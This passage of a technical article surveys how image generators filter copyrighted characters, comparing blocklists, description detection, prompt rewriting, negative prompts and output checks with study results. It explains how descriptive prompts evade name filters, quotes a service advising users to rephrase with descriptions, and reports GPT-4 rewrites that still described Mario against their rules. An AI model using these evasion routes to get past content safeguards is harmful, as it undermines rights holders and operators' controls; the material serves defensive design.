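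A filter that blocked the word "Snoopy" would have refused both requests, since both contain it. The decision therefore probably came from a model that judged the request as a whole, and a few irrelevant words can change such a model's decision. The decision can also vary when the same prompt is repeated. Tom's Hardware had found that Bing could reject a prompt as "unsafe" and then accept it when the tester sent it again. Landymore doesn't say how often each prompt was tried, so the second request may have succeeded partly by chance.

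An operator whose image generator must never draw Snoopy should block that name with a fixed rule, and let the language model add refusals but not override the rule. Some harmless requests will then fail, such as one for a snoopy neighbour. Letting the model decide makes more sense for names like Link or Rose, which are mostly used as ordinary words. Testers should send each prompt that names a character several times, because the model may refuse it once and accept it the next time.

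### Misspelt names

Misspelling a character's name is an easy way to get a prompt past a list of blocked names, but He et al. found that even minor misspellings generally failed to produce the character. The likely reason is that the text encoder splits "Mraio" into different tokens from "Mario", and few training captions link those tokens to a red cap and a moustache.

So fuzzy matching, which also refuses prompts containing words close to a listed name, would help little. "Maria" is one letter away from "Mario", and "else" is one letter away from "Elsa". A filter that allowed for one wrong letter would refuse many innocent prompts to stop misspelled requests that mostly fail anyway. But common variants such as "Spiderman" belong on the list as aliases, because people also write them in captions.

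The finding is from 2024 and from open models that receive the user's text exactly as typed. It may not hold for a service where a language model rewrites the prompt first. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the prompts that DALL·E 3 received, and a language model can easily correct "Mraio" to "Mario". The operator of such a service should run the name check on both the original and the rewritten prompt.

### Keeping the list current

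A list of blocked terms can change within minutes, faster than any change to a model's weights. 404 Media's *Bing Generates Disney Logos, Definitely Won’t Incur Disney’s Wrath* describes such changes in late 2023, after Disney had reportedly complained to Microsoft. One Monday morning, Bing rejected the prompt "Disney" as a violation of its content policy. A few minutes later, "Disney logo" produced perfect logos, and "Disney" alone produced Donald Duck in front of the Magic Kingdom castle. The rules changed several times while the reporter was writing the article.

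Deciding what to put on the list takes much longer than adding it. Google's image generators were still producing Disney characters almost two weeks after the legal demand became public, and adding names to a filter can't have caused the delay. Microsoft's form relied on affected people and organisations to come forward. OpenAI promised to maintain a blocklist of living artists and update it "as required", which at least makes OpenAI responsible for the upkeep.

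There is some evidence that updating a blocklist helps. An early version of DALL·E 3 produced public figures in 2.5% of pictures from a set of synthetic prompts. OpenAI then extended its blocklist, and the launch version produced none from 500 such prompts. But OpenAI also added refusals, prompt rewriting and a check on the finished pictures, so the improvement can't be attributed to the blocklist alone.

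Entries also go out of date. Studios release new characters every year, old ones enter the public domain, and licences change who may draw which characters. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 250 characters to OpenAI for three years, so OpenAI could allow a name that Google had to block. Each entry should record who owns the character, which versions are protected, and when someone last checked. After every change, the operator should rerun the named prompts and the permitted ones, since a new entry can also block a harmless word.

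## How describing a character gets past a name check

Even a complete, up-to-date list of names catches only prompts that contain one of them. A user can instead describe how a character looks or what the character does, and the generator will often draw that character.

The best-known example is "videogame, plumber", which He and colleagues found consistently produced Mario. A filter that searches this prompt for "Mario" and his aliases finds nothing. A language model that judges what the user is asking for may also let it through, because it reads as a request for a plumber. The image model still draws Mario because its training captions linked those words to him.

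Luxi He and colleagues call this effect indirect anchoring. A longer description can also work by spelling out the character's features. If a prompt lists a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls, a model never trained on images of Mario could get close to him just by following the instructions. "Videogame, plumber" mentions none of these features, so the model has to supply them from its weights. Concept erasure, which edits those weights, might break the link between "plumber" and Mario, but a model that can still draw caps, moustaches and overalls can still combine them when a user asks.

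### Names, descriptions and keywords compared

In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues tested whether image generators can reproduce characters from descriptions that omit their names. They mainly used Playground v2.5, an open model, and ran it without any filter. When prompts included the character's name, the model generated about 60% of the 50 characters. The researchers then had GPT-4 describe each character in about 60 words without using the name. With these descriptions, the model generated about 48%, so leaving out the name reduced the number of characters generated by only about a fifth.

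Short lists of keywords worked nearly as well as full descriptions. GPT-4 suggested 50 keywords for each character, and the researchers tested the ones they expected to work best. The five that appeared most often with the character's name in LAION captions produced 19.7 of the 50 characters on average, compared with 21 for full descriptions in the same set of runs. The top 20 keywords produced more characters than the descriptions did.

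When the researchers changed one random letter in each name, the model produced only 8 of the 50 characters. Describing characters in five ordinary words produced more than twice as many. An operator who has finished the list of names and aliases will therefore gain more from working on descriptions than from catching misspellings.

These are small experiments on famous characters. With 50 characters, a result of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the automatic detector also made mistakes. But another research group, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), also found in *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* that descriptive details alone could produce characters owned by companies such as Marvel and Nintendo. According to Hoag and colleagues, that study covered six characters and used human judges.

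He and colleagues also tried DALL·E 3, which blocked prompts containing a character's name. Some of the 60-word descriptions got through and produced pictures that closely resembled the characters. The researchers published examples but no success rate, so the experiment shows that descriptions could bypass the block in 2024 but not how often they did.

### What makes a word a trigger

Luxi He and colleagues ranked the keywords in two main ways, each corresponding to a different explanation of why ordinary words can produce a character.

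The first ranking uses co-occurrence, the number of documents that contain both the keyword and the character's name. If the model learned to associate keywords with the character from its training captions, words that often appear with the name should be effective at producing the character.

The second uses embedding similarity. An embedding is the vector that a text encoder produces for a piece of text. The researchers ran the name and each keyword through the image model's own encoder and compared the results:

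similarity = (n · w) / (‖n‖ ‖w‖)

Here n is the vector for the name, averaged over its tokens, and w is the vector for the keyword. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a keyword scores high, the denoiser receives input similar to what it would get from the name, so it may well draw the same character.

The top 20 keywords from either ranking produced more characters than the full descriptions did. For most numbers of keywords, ranking by co-occurrence in LAION captions worked better than ranking by embedding similarity or keeping GPT-4's order, which again fits the idea that captions create the link.

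Embedding similarity explains only part of the effect. In another experiment, He and colleagues generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by similarity to the name. The most similar descriptions produced 24 characters (26 according to their appendix), and the least similar still produced 16. Those 16 could come from links that the denoiser learned separately or from the model drawing the features listed in the description, and the experiment doesn't show which.

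It also doesn't show how often an arbitrary pair of words produces a character, because every keyword came from a list that GPT-4 had written about that character.

If captions create the link, famous characters should be easier to trigger, since more captioned pictures show them. Hoag and colleagues did find that generators produced their more popular subjects 1.7 times as often as less popular ones. Some of that gap may come from the detector, which probably recognises famous subjects more easily.

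Adding the trigger words to a blocklist is impractical because most words that describe a character's clothes, job or surroundings are ordinary words, such as "plumber".

### Fourteen generators in March 2026

The Sony AI test by Hoag and colleagues is the broadest check of whether current filters catch descriptions. It uses five types of prompt, with 1,809 prompts covering 201 subjects. Two types include the subject's name, either alone or with a description. The other three leave out the name and use a keyword list, a 30-word description or a 60-word description.

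The three strictest services, Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2, each refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject. Most of the prompts they accepted were for company logos, which make up 39 of the 201 subjects (19%). They refused almost every prompt that named a character or celebrity.

On average across all 14 generators, only 7–8% of prompts in each of the three description types were refused, and 27–28% produced a picture with recognisable protected content, compared with about 50% of prompts that named the character. Leaving out the name therefore roughly halved the average rate of protected content, but it made almost no difference at the three strictest services, where the name check blocked most of the named prompts.

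These averages include logos and celebrities. The appendix gives separate results for each category, shown here for the 60-word descriptions:

| Category | Number of subjects | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 38 | 15% | 48% |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 43 | 9% | 27% |
| Video game characters | 35 | 8% | 28% |
| Company logos | 39 | 2% | 31% |
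| Celebrities | 46 | 6% | 8% |

Weighting the three character categories by their number of subjects gives a refusal rate of about 11% and an occurrence rate of about 34%. Keyword lists give nearly the same result. The headline occurrence rate is therefore too low for characters alone, mostly because celebrities pull it down. An actor's face is much harder to describe than Batman's costume, and Hoag and colleagues note that their descriptions of some celebrities were rather generic.

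The 11% also includes the three open-weight models, which never refused anything. The eleven hosted services refused, on average, about 14% of these character descriptions.

The differences between services are large. The next table applies the same weighting to the 60-word descriptions of characters for seven of the generators:

| Generator | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 56% | 16% |
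| Amazon Nova Canvas | 30% | 11% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 20% | 34% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 12% | 28% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 8% | 24% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 5% | 48% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open-weight) | 0% | 39% |

Each row is based on 232 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points don't mean much. But Gen-4 Image refused nearly every character when prompts used names and only 12% of the same characters when prompts used descriptions, as one would expect from a service that relies mostly on a name check.

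Titan Image G2 refused over half of the descriptions, so it does more than look for names. Across all categories, its refusal rate rose from 29% for 30-word descriptions to 42% for 60-word ones, perhaps because longer descriptions contain more clues. Nova Canvas refused far fewer descriptions but also produced fewer characters. Its model may be worse at drawing them, or the service may have other controls. Outsiders can't tell which from this test because they see only the final result.

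Hoag and colleagues warn that their prompts may have raised the refusal rates. A language model wrote the descriptions, and some services may use language models in their filters, which could make such text easier to catch. The researchers also gave the writing model each subject's category and origin, such as the film or game series, and some of that context ended up in the prompts. A keyword list for Daniel Craig, for instance, includes "real-life celebrity" and "actor". People writing their own descriptions might meet fewer refusals than this test suggests.

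The occurrence rates are less certain than the refusal rates because they also depend on an imperfect detector. The services may also have changed since March.

### Accident and evasion

Some users describe a character because the service has refused the name. Others want a generic video game plumber and may not notice that they have received Nintendo's Mario.

Current tests don't separate these two groups. Hoag and colleagues use their described prompts to represent both everyday users with no particular character in mind and people trying to get around a filter. But a language model wrote each description after being given the character's name. Someone who wants a generic heroine is unlikely to write 60 words that match Wonder Woman's costume. The Sony rates therefore give an operator much more information about deliberate evasion than about accidents.

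*InGuard* provides a little evidence on how often generators produce protected characters by accident. Its test set contains 7,501 prompts that don't ask for any of its five protected characters, including some that describe lookalikes. Only about two to five of these prompts, depending on the generator, produced one of the five characters, although the language model that judged the pictures counted only very close matches. The prompts aren't a sample of what people normally type, and a large service has to consider far more than five characters. Still, the results suggest that accidents are rare for most prompts and concentrated in a few phrases like "videogame, plumber".

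Even if accidents are rare, He and colleagues warn that users may be legally liable for characters they produced unintentionally. The risk may be greatest with obscure characters, because a user who has never heard of the character has no reason to hold the picture back. For example, someone who asked for a cartoon mascot for a bakery could put it on the shop sign without knowing that it belongs to a studio.

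The two groups also need different responses. A refusal is reasonable for someone trying to get Spider-Man without using his name, but for someone who wants any plumber, the best result is a picture of one who isn't a copyrighted character. A prompt filter can't provide that, and the wording of a short prompt often doesn't show which kind of user wrote it.

Higgsfield, which offers image and video generation, blocks prompts that name characters from Disney, Marvel and other major franchises. But its own help page, *Why was my generation blocked for copyright or IP?*, advises users to "rephrase using descriptive language instead of proper names". The examples replace the names Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse with descriptions of the characters' costumes or features.

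Higgsfield says on the same page that it doesn't support generating protected characters and that the advice is for people whose original work was blocked by mistake. Mistaken blocks are a real problem, and Higgsfield admits that it can't lift most of them. But a user with an original character would have no reason to type "Spider-Man". Whatever the intention, the examples show users how to replace a character's name with a description. Higgsfield doesn't publish how often its own checks catch the result, and some of the models it offers, such as Seedance, run a separate check that could still refuse it.

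### What a stricter filter refuses

An operator can also try to catch descriptions. He et al. tested one filter that asked a language model whether the prompt resembled any copyrighted character, and another that compared the prompt's embedding with those of stored character descriptions and flagged the prompt if the similarity was above 0.7.

The language model and the comparison program both worked well on the test set of 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts. The language model caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. The comparison program caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%. At these rates, even the language model would wrongly refuse about 33,000 of every million ordinary requests.

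The researchers chose the ordinary prompts in that test because those prompts were unlikely to raise copyright problems. The test therefore left out the requests that a filter for descriptions is most likely to get wrong, such as those for a plumber, a cartoon mouse or a superhero in a cape, and its false-positive rate is weak evidence of how the filter would handle them.

*InGuard*'s results don't show whether its prompt classifier can catch a character who is described but not named. The classifier recognised over 99% of the prompts for the five protected characters, but those prompts contained the characters' names. The test set also counts a round blue robot animal without ears as a harmless lookalike, although that description fits Doraemon himself, a blue robot cat with no ears.

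Scenario's *IP Detection*, updated in August 2026, describes a filter that business customers can switch on for all their generations. The filter covers a fictional character's "signature look" as well as the name, but it doesn't flag generic types such as "a caped superhero". Customers can also write extra rules in plain language, for example to protect a client's mascot.

Scenario's rule is sensible, but it doesn't stop generic words from producing specific characters. The prompt "videogame, plumber" should probably pass because it describes a type of person, not Mario's look. The filter checks the prompt and any input images before generation, but it doesn't check the resulting picture. Scenario publishes no error rates for the filter.

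A stricter filter catches more protected content but also refuses more legitimate requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects using pairs of prompts, each made up of an acceptable request that sounds risky and a harmful version of the same request. Across five image services and several kinds of risk, the services that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more of the acceptable ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

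The results for copyright show the trade-off within one model. Cheng and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 both through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and through the ChatGPT website:

| DALL·E 3 through | Harmful copyright prompts refused | Acceptable copyright prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| The API | 34.5% | 5.5% |
| The website | 72% | 47% |

The website's refusal rate was 37.5 percentage points higher than the API's for harmful prompts and 41.5 points higher for acceptable ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both used the same filters, with stricter settings on the website, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

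The 47% is much higher than an ordinary user would experience, because the researchers selected prompts that another model tended to refuse. The copyright prompts also cover all kinds of protected material, not only characters, and the services tested are now old. The figures are mainly useful for showing how quickly mistaken refusals can rise when an operator tightens a filter.

Some of those refusals may have been justified, because an acceptable prompt can produce an unacceptable picture, as when a request for a plumber produces Mario. When Cheng and colleagues had three vision-language models judge the pictures from the acceptable copyright prompts, the harmful content rate was 16.5% for the API and only 2% for the website.

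An operator who wants to catch descriptions should test the filter on harmless prompts that resemble descriptions of protected characters, and run the same prompts through the generator with the filter off. Refusing "a plumber at work" is a mistake if the generator draws an ordinary plumber, but if it draws Mario, the operator has a reason to intervene even though the user's request was innocent.

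## Rewriting the prompt and steering away from the character

If a request for a plumber produces Mario, the operator can try to return a different plumber instead of refusing. Prompt rewriting and negative prompts both do this without changing the weights. They work much better together than alone, but a negative prompt for Mario only helps if the system has already identified Mario as the character to avoid.

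### Prompt rewriting

A rewriting system sends the user's text and a set of rules to a language model, and the image model receives only the language model's answer. OpenAI used this method for DALL·E 3. Hoag and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for that model lists five safety measures, and only the one on rewriting prompts specifically mentions intellectual property.

To test prompt rewriting on open models, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 a version of DALL·E's instructions, which others had extracted from OpenAI's system. They barred GPT-4 from naming or describing copyrighted characters and required it to write about "a specific different character" with different colours, hair or other defining features. Given the prompt "Mario", GPT-4 described a robust, middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache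 and a red cap.

The rewritten prompt no longer names Mario but still describes him, much like the prompts people use to get past a name check. GPT-4 broke the rule, probably because it also had to stay close to what the user wanted, and most of what a user expects from Mario also makes him recognisable. Another rule may have made this worse by requiring GPT-4 to state the descent of every person in the picture, which could explain "Italian". Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling GenAI Copyright Issues*, examined prompts that defeat their own method and found that the phrase "Italian plumber" seemed strongly linked to Mario.

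On Playground v2.5, rewriting prompts that named the characters cut the number of characters detected from 30.3 to 14.3 out of 50, averaged over three runs. On the same model, 60-word descriptions written to match the characters produced 21, so the rewritten prompts were only about a third less likely to produce the character than a deliberate description.

Leftover trigger words explain some of the failures. He and colleagues counted how many of each character's five strongest keywords from LAION captions remained in the rewritten prompts. Failed rewrites contained 0.67 keywords on average, and successful ones contained 0.39. An operator could search each rewrite for these words and send it back if any remain, but this would miss at least a third of the failed rewrites, because an average of 0.67 means that at least that many contained none of the five.

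Choosing among several rewrites doesn't help much either. When the researchers generated 100 rewrites for each character and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to that of the character's name, the closest ones produced 20 characters and the most distant still produced 12.

A system can also check the generated picture before rewriting the prompt again. In *CopyJudge* (2025), a vision-language model compares the generated picture with a picture of the protected character and explains what they have in common. A language model then revises the prompt to use less distinctive expressions. This could catch features that survive the first rewrite, but it needs a reference picture of the right character and at least one extra round of generation.

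### Negative prompts

In the guidance formula, a negative prompt takes the place of the empty text:

prediction = avoided + scale × (requested − avoided)

Suppose that, for one number in the grid, the denoiser predicts 0.20 with an empty text, 0.24 with the user's request for a plumber, and 0.27 with "Mario". Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.24 − 0.20) = 0.50, which is well past the prediction for "Mario". With "Mario" as the negative prompt, the result is 0.27 + 7.5 × (0.24 − 0.27) = 0.045. The picture moves away from whatever the model associates with Mario's name but still follows the rest of the request.

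Using a negative prompt adds almost no computation, because guidance needs a second prediction anyway. But some fast models are trained to work without that second prediction, so an ordinary negative prompt has no effect on them.

The formula also shows why a negative prompt works poorly when the user's prompt is just a character's name. If the user types "Mario" and the operator's negative prompt is also "Mario", the requested and avoided predictions are identical, so the bracket is zero. The program is left with the plain prediction for Mario, which is no longer exaggerated but isn't pushed away from him either. In He and colleagues' test of this setup, detections fell only from 30.3 to 23.7.

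A test by the reinsurer Munich Re found larger reductions from using the character's name alone as a negative prompt. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, people judged pictures of the same 50 characters. Adding the negative prompt cut the share of infringing pictures from 68% to 12% on Stable Diffusion 2, from 78% to 16% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 66% to 44% on PixArt. The main prompts were full sentences containing the name, so they weren't identical to the negative prompt, and the guidance was stronger, at 7.5 instead of 3. Both differences should make the negative prompt more effective, but the models and judges also differed.

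With the stronger steering, Stable Diffusion 3 returned only an empty background for some characters. That avoids infringement, but a user would probably prefer a refusal with an explanation.

### Using both together

Rewriting removes the character's name from the request, which helps the negative prompt steer the image away from the character. In tests on Playground v2.5, He and colleagues combined rewriting with several negative prompts. The table shows the average number of characters detected out of 50.

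| Negative prompt | User's named prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and 10 keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Character's name and 5 LAION keywords | 20.7 | 5.0 |
| Character's name and 10 keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Using "copyrighted character" as a negative prompt did not help, presumably because few captions describe a picture that way. An operator therefore can't use one general negative prompt for every request. The negative prompt has to contain the character's name or words closely tied to that character.

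The best combination of prompt rewriting and negative prompts cut detections from 30.3 to 4.3, and the pictures still matched the general request. CONS, which measures whether a picture shows the kind of thing the user asked for, was 0.75 with no control, 0.80 with rewriting, 0.72 to 0.75 with the best negative prompts, and 0.81 with both. The researchers think rewriting raised the score because rewritten prompts contain more detail. But CONS only checks a broad trait, such as "cartoon mouse". If the user wanted a plumber in a red hat and the negative prompt includes "red hat", the hat may disappear without affecting the score.

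The combination also worked on other open models:

| Model | Detected with no control | Detected with both | CONS before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 | 0.75, 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 | 0.73, 0.77 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 | 0.79, 0.79 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 | 0.71, 0.72 |

VideoFusion, a video model, improved less, from 28.3 to 11.3. The detector makes mistakes, so the small differences between the best results don't mean much, but the drop from about 30 to below 5 is too large for detector errors to explain.

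### Knowing which character to avoid

In their experiments, He and colleagues chose each negative prompt knowing which character the request was for. They say they assume a real system would have some way to find this out. A list of names is enough when the prompt names the character, but for "videogame, plumber" the system has to connect two ordinary words with Mario before it can steer away from him.

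The researchers' two filters for prompts that describe a character caught over 90% of them, but those scores only measure whether the filters can tell that a prompt resembles some protected character. A negative prompt needs the right name, so a system that recognises a superhero but picks Superman instead of Captain America will steer the image generator away from the wrong character.

An appendix to the same paper shows what happens with described prompts when the system does have the right name. The researchers left the user's text as it was and added the character's name as the negative prompt:

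| User's prompt | Detected with no control | Detected with the name as negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 LAION keywords | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 |
| 60-word description | 21.0 | 10.3 |

CONS hardly changed. The negative prompt halved the detections for full descriptions, but with 20 keywords it removed only about a quarter. So even with perfect identification, many characters still appear if the negative prompt is used alone.

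Putting every protected name in the negative prompt avoids the need to identify the character, but it worked less well in one test than naming only that character. *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* (2024) tested both methods on Stable Diffusion XL with descriptions of Spider-Man. With no control, 76.6% of the pictures infringed, compared with 42.6% when the negative prompt listed all the protected names and 5.8% when it contained only Spider-Man's. A long list probably weakens the push away from each character. The study covered only six characters, but a studio's catalogue may contain hundreds, too many to name within the 77 tokens that the text encoders in the tested Stable Diffusion models accept.

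The study's own method, TRIM, identifies the character from the picture instead. It blocks prompts that contain a protected name and draws the others normally. GPT-4V then checks the picture against a list of protected characters. If it finds one, the system redraws the picture with that character's name as the negative prompt. Five people judged pictures made from prompts that described a character without naming it, with 100 descriptions per character. On Stable Diffusion XL, the share of pictures judged to show the character fell from 93.8% to 6.4% for Superman, from 50.8% to 1.6% for Batman, and from 48.6% to zero for Iron Man.

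These results are more convincing than those from tests that supply the right name, because TRIM has to find the name itself. But they cover only five very famous superheroes, which GPT-4V is likely to recognize. Each flagged request also takes two rounds of generation, and the published procedure returns the second picture without checking it. The average CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, fell modestly from 31.7 to 29.7. Some drop is unavoidable when the prompt describes Spider-Man and the picture has to show someone else.

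### Drawing twenty pictures and keeping the most ordinary one

Chiba-Okabe and Su's method, PREGen, starts from the idea that copyright protects distinctive features more strongly than common ones. Mickey Mouse has strong protection because he looks very different from most pictures of mice. A system could therefore generate many pictures for the same request and return the most typical one.

GPT-4 first rewrites the user's text without references to copyrighted characters, then writes 20 variations of the result. The image model draws each variation with a negative prompt made of the character's name and five LAION keywords. For each picture yᵢ, the program calculates an originality score:

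originality(yᵢ) = average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over the other 19 pictures

Here d is the distance between two pictures, measured as one minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. The system returns the picture with the lowest score. If 19 pictures show various plumbers and one shows Mario, Mario should be the outlier. If most of them show Mario, the same rule will select a picture of him, which is why PREGen varies the wording so much.

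The "standard method" in the next table combines prompt rewriting with the same kind of negative prompt, but uses only one picture. The figures are again averages out of 50.

| Model and prompt | No control | Standard method | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5, named | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α, named | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, named | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Playground v2.5, described | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
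| PixArt-α, described | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, described | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

PREGen tested prompts that describe a character without naming it. The results look excellent, but the standard method had already removed at least nine-tenths of those characters, so the other 19 pictures added very little. The system was also given the correct character name for each description. In He and colleagues' test, the language model missed 6% of such prompts. If a real detector missed as many, and those prompts went through without any control, they would add nearly one character to each score, about as many as the standard method let through in total.

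Generating 20 pictures is also slow. At the 5.1 seconds per picture that He and colleagues measured for Playground v2.5 on two data-centre chips, a user would wait 102 seconds if the system drew them one after another. Stable Diffusion XL, at 36.4 seconds each, would take 12 minutes. Ten pictures were enough to match or beat the standard method, which halves the time. Chiba-Okabe and Su also found signs that PREGen's pictures depart further from the details of the user's original prompt. An operator would therefore want to use PREGen only on requests that a detector has flagged.

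### Asking the image model to be original

The Munich Re researchers tried adding instructions to the prompt. In the "task instruction" version, they asked for a unique character with "inventive shapes, different colors, and fantastical clothing" that is legally distinct from copyrighted material. In the "chain-of-thought" version, they told the model to imagine a new interpretation, add a creative twist, and then check that the picture is legally distinct.

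Chain-of-thought prompting comes from language models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering. The diffusion models in this test can't, so the instructions just become part of the encoded text. A phrase such as "different colors" may change the picture, but "legally distinct" probably has little effect on the denoiser. The researchers also suspect that the task instruction sometimes worked better because of the words about shapes, colours and clothing.

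The table shows the share of the 50 characters that human judges considered infringing:

| Control | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Task instruction only | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Chain-of-thought only | 38% | 80% | 62% |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Both, with task instruction | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Both, with chain-of-thought | 0% | 2% | 6% |

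On the two stronger models, the instructions had almost no effect on their own. The good result on Stable Diffusion 2 also somewhat overstates how well they work, because the researchers chose the task instruction's wording by comparing versions on that model. Adding chain-of-thought to the other two controls on Stable Diffusion 3 reduced infringing characters from five to one. That drop could well be chance, but the instructions are so easy to add that an operator loses little by trying them.

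This study's rewritten prompts are lists of keywords such as "red hat, mustache, blue overalls and white gloves". They look just like descriptions a user might write, but the system started with the character's name and used it as the negative prompt. The study didn't test descriptions written by users. Without the negative prompt, the keyword lists still produced infringing pictures for 38% of characters on Stable Diffusion 3.

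### Replacing the name inside the encoded text

Rewriting the prompt often changes the whole picture, because even one new word can alter the layout. *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the prompt alone and replaces the vectors that represent the character in the encoded text with a substitute prepared in advance, called an anchor. The InGuard system weakens those vectors instead of replacing them.

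One method learns an anchor for each character while keeping the image model's weights fixed. Training rewards the anchor for producing the same rough outline as the character and penalises it for reproducing the details in a reference picture. For Snoopy, the result should be a figure of about the same size and shape that doesn't look like Snoopy up close.

When a prompt contains a listed term for the character, the system lets the model draw normally until the layout has settled, then replaces the character's vectors with the anchor for the remaining steps. It also blends the anchor into the vectors that mark the end of the text, because these carry some of the character's identity. Without this blending, the detection rate was 12.7% instead of 6.0%.

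Li and colleagues tested 80 animated characters with 100 pictures each. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the vision-language model LLaVA recognised the character in 66.9% of pictures with no control, 11.1% with an ordinary negative prompt and 6.0% with the anchor. A second detector, BLIP-3, recognised it in 64.7%, 11.5% and 4.0%, respectively. Anchors also kept the rest of the picture closer to the original than negative prompts did. The method worked on newer models too, where LLaVA recognised the character in 5.6% of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 7.9% from Z-Image.

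Operators can also choose how much of the character to remove:

new vector = anchor + α × (character − anchor)

The character is absent at α = 0 and fully restored at α = 1. Intermediate values seem useful for characters whose owners tolerate some resemblance, but the right value is hard to find. For Winnie the Pooh and Stitch, recognition rose sharply within a small range of α.

Keeping the outline also carries some legal risk. Mickey Mouse's ears are part of his outline, and a person might recognise him from a shape that an automatic detector misses. The study measured removal only with automatic detectors.

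The researchers do not report a separate test of prompts that describe a character without naming it. The replacement happens only when a prompt contains a term from the prepared list, so a description that uses none of those terms would be left unchanged. Adding a common word such as "plumber" to the list would affect everyone who asks for a plumber.

### Steering an autoregressive generator

Most of these methods depend on denoising steps, which autoregressive generators may not have. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, that autoregressive image models have received far less attention than diffusion models.

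*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one attempt to fill that gap. It works on Infinity-2B, an open model that builds a picture from a series of grids. The first grid has a single cell, and each later one adds detail. The model scores the possible values for each cell, then picks among them. Guidance can act on these scores much as it acts on noise predictions.

ScaleErasure runs the model again with the unwanted character as the text, and once more with a harmless replacement. Where the scores seem to relate to the character, it uses:

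score = unconditional + scale × (replacement − unwanted)

An early grid has so few cells that one of them may represent both Pikachu and the grass behind him. ScaleErasure therefore skips the two smallest grids, stops after the eighth, and changes only the cells and parts of cells that appear most closely tied to the character. Stopping early limits the delay, so each picture takes 2.54 seconds instead of 2.33.

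The evidence that ScaleErasure works on characters is thin. The researchers tested only Pikachu and SpongeBob, with 50 prompts each, and set a separate threshold for each character. They measured success by CLIP similarity and didn't test whether people could still recognise the characters. ScaleErasure had the best average trade-off between removing these two and preserving others, scoring 8.62 against 7.19 for the next method, but this doesn't show how many of the 100 pictures still contained Pikachu or SpongeBob. The study reports no test of prompts that describe a character without naming it. OpenAI could try something similar on its own autoregressive generators, but outsiders can't, because the method needs access to the model's internal scores.

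### Why this kind of "erasure" can be switched off

Rewriting, negative prompts, TRIM and PREGen leave the model's weights unchanged. So do ScaleErasure, despite its name, and the method that Li and colleagues describe as erasing characters. All of them are instructions in the program that runs the model, so the model can draw Mario as well as before once the program stops using them.

Switching these interventions off takes very little skill. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the negative prompt empty, send the user's text directly to the encoder, or download the standard program without the anchors. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since an operator can reverse the intervention or limit it to certain uses. That is true for a hosted service, but when anyone can download the model, any user can remove the protection.

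Shi and colleagues place prompt rewriting, guidance during generation, and the removal of concepts from a trained model in the same category because all three limit what a model produces. This grouping makes it easy to miss that only the last changes the model's weights. A rights holder who hears that a company has "erased" a character should ask whether the company changed the weights. If the company releases its model, anyone can compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, for the weights before and after the claimed erasure. Matching checksums mean that the weights are the same and the character is still in them. Different checksums show that the weights file changed, but not that the character was removed.

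## Checking the picture before it is shown

An output filter checks the finished picture and withholds it if it shows a protected character, regardless of how the user worded the prompt. If one user types "Batman" and another describes a black cowl and a bat on the chest, and both prompts produce Batman, the filter can recognise the same costume in both pictures. In *EDGE-Shield*, Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in which the generator Qwen-Image drew Mickey Mouse both from a prompt with his name and from "Mouse famous cartoon character, old, black and white".

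### Three ways to recognise a character

An operator can compare each new picture with stored reference pictures of the protected characters. An image encoder turns every reference into an embedding in advance, then does the same for the new picture, and the program finds the closest match:

withhold the picture if the highest similarity to any reference > threshold

Protecting a new character takes one more reference picture and no training. But the right threshold depends on the encoder, so an operator who changes encoders has to set it again. In Taniguchi and colleagues' tests, about 0.7 worked best for three encoders and about 0.4 for a fourth.

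Another option is to train a classifier on pictures of the listed characters. The conventional filter that Alibaba's researchers built to compare with *InGuard* works this way. It is small and fast, but it can identify only the characters on its list, so adding a new one requires collecting pictures and training it again.

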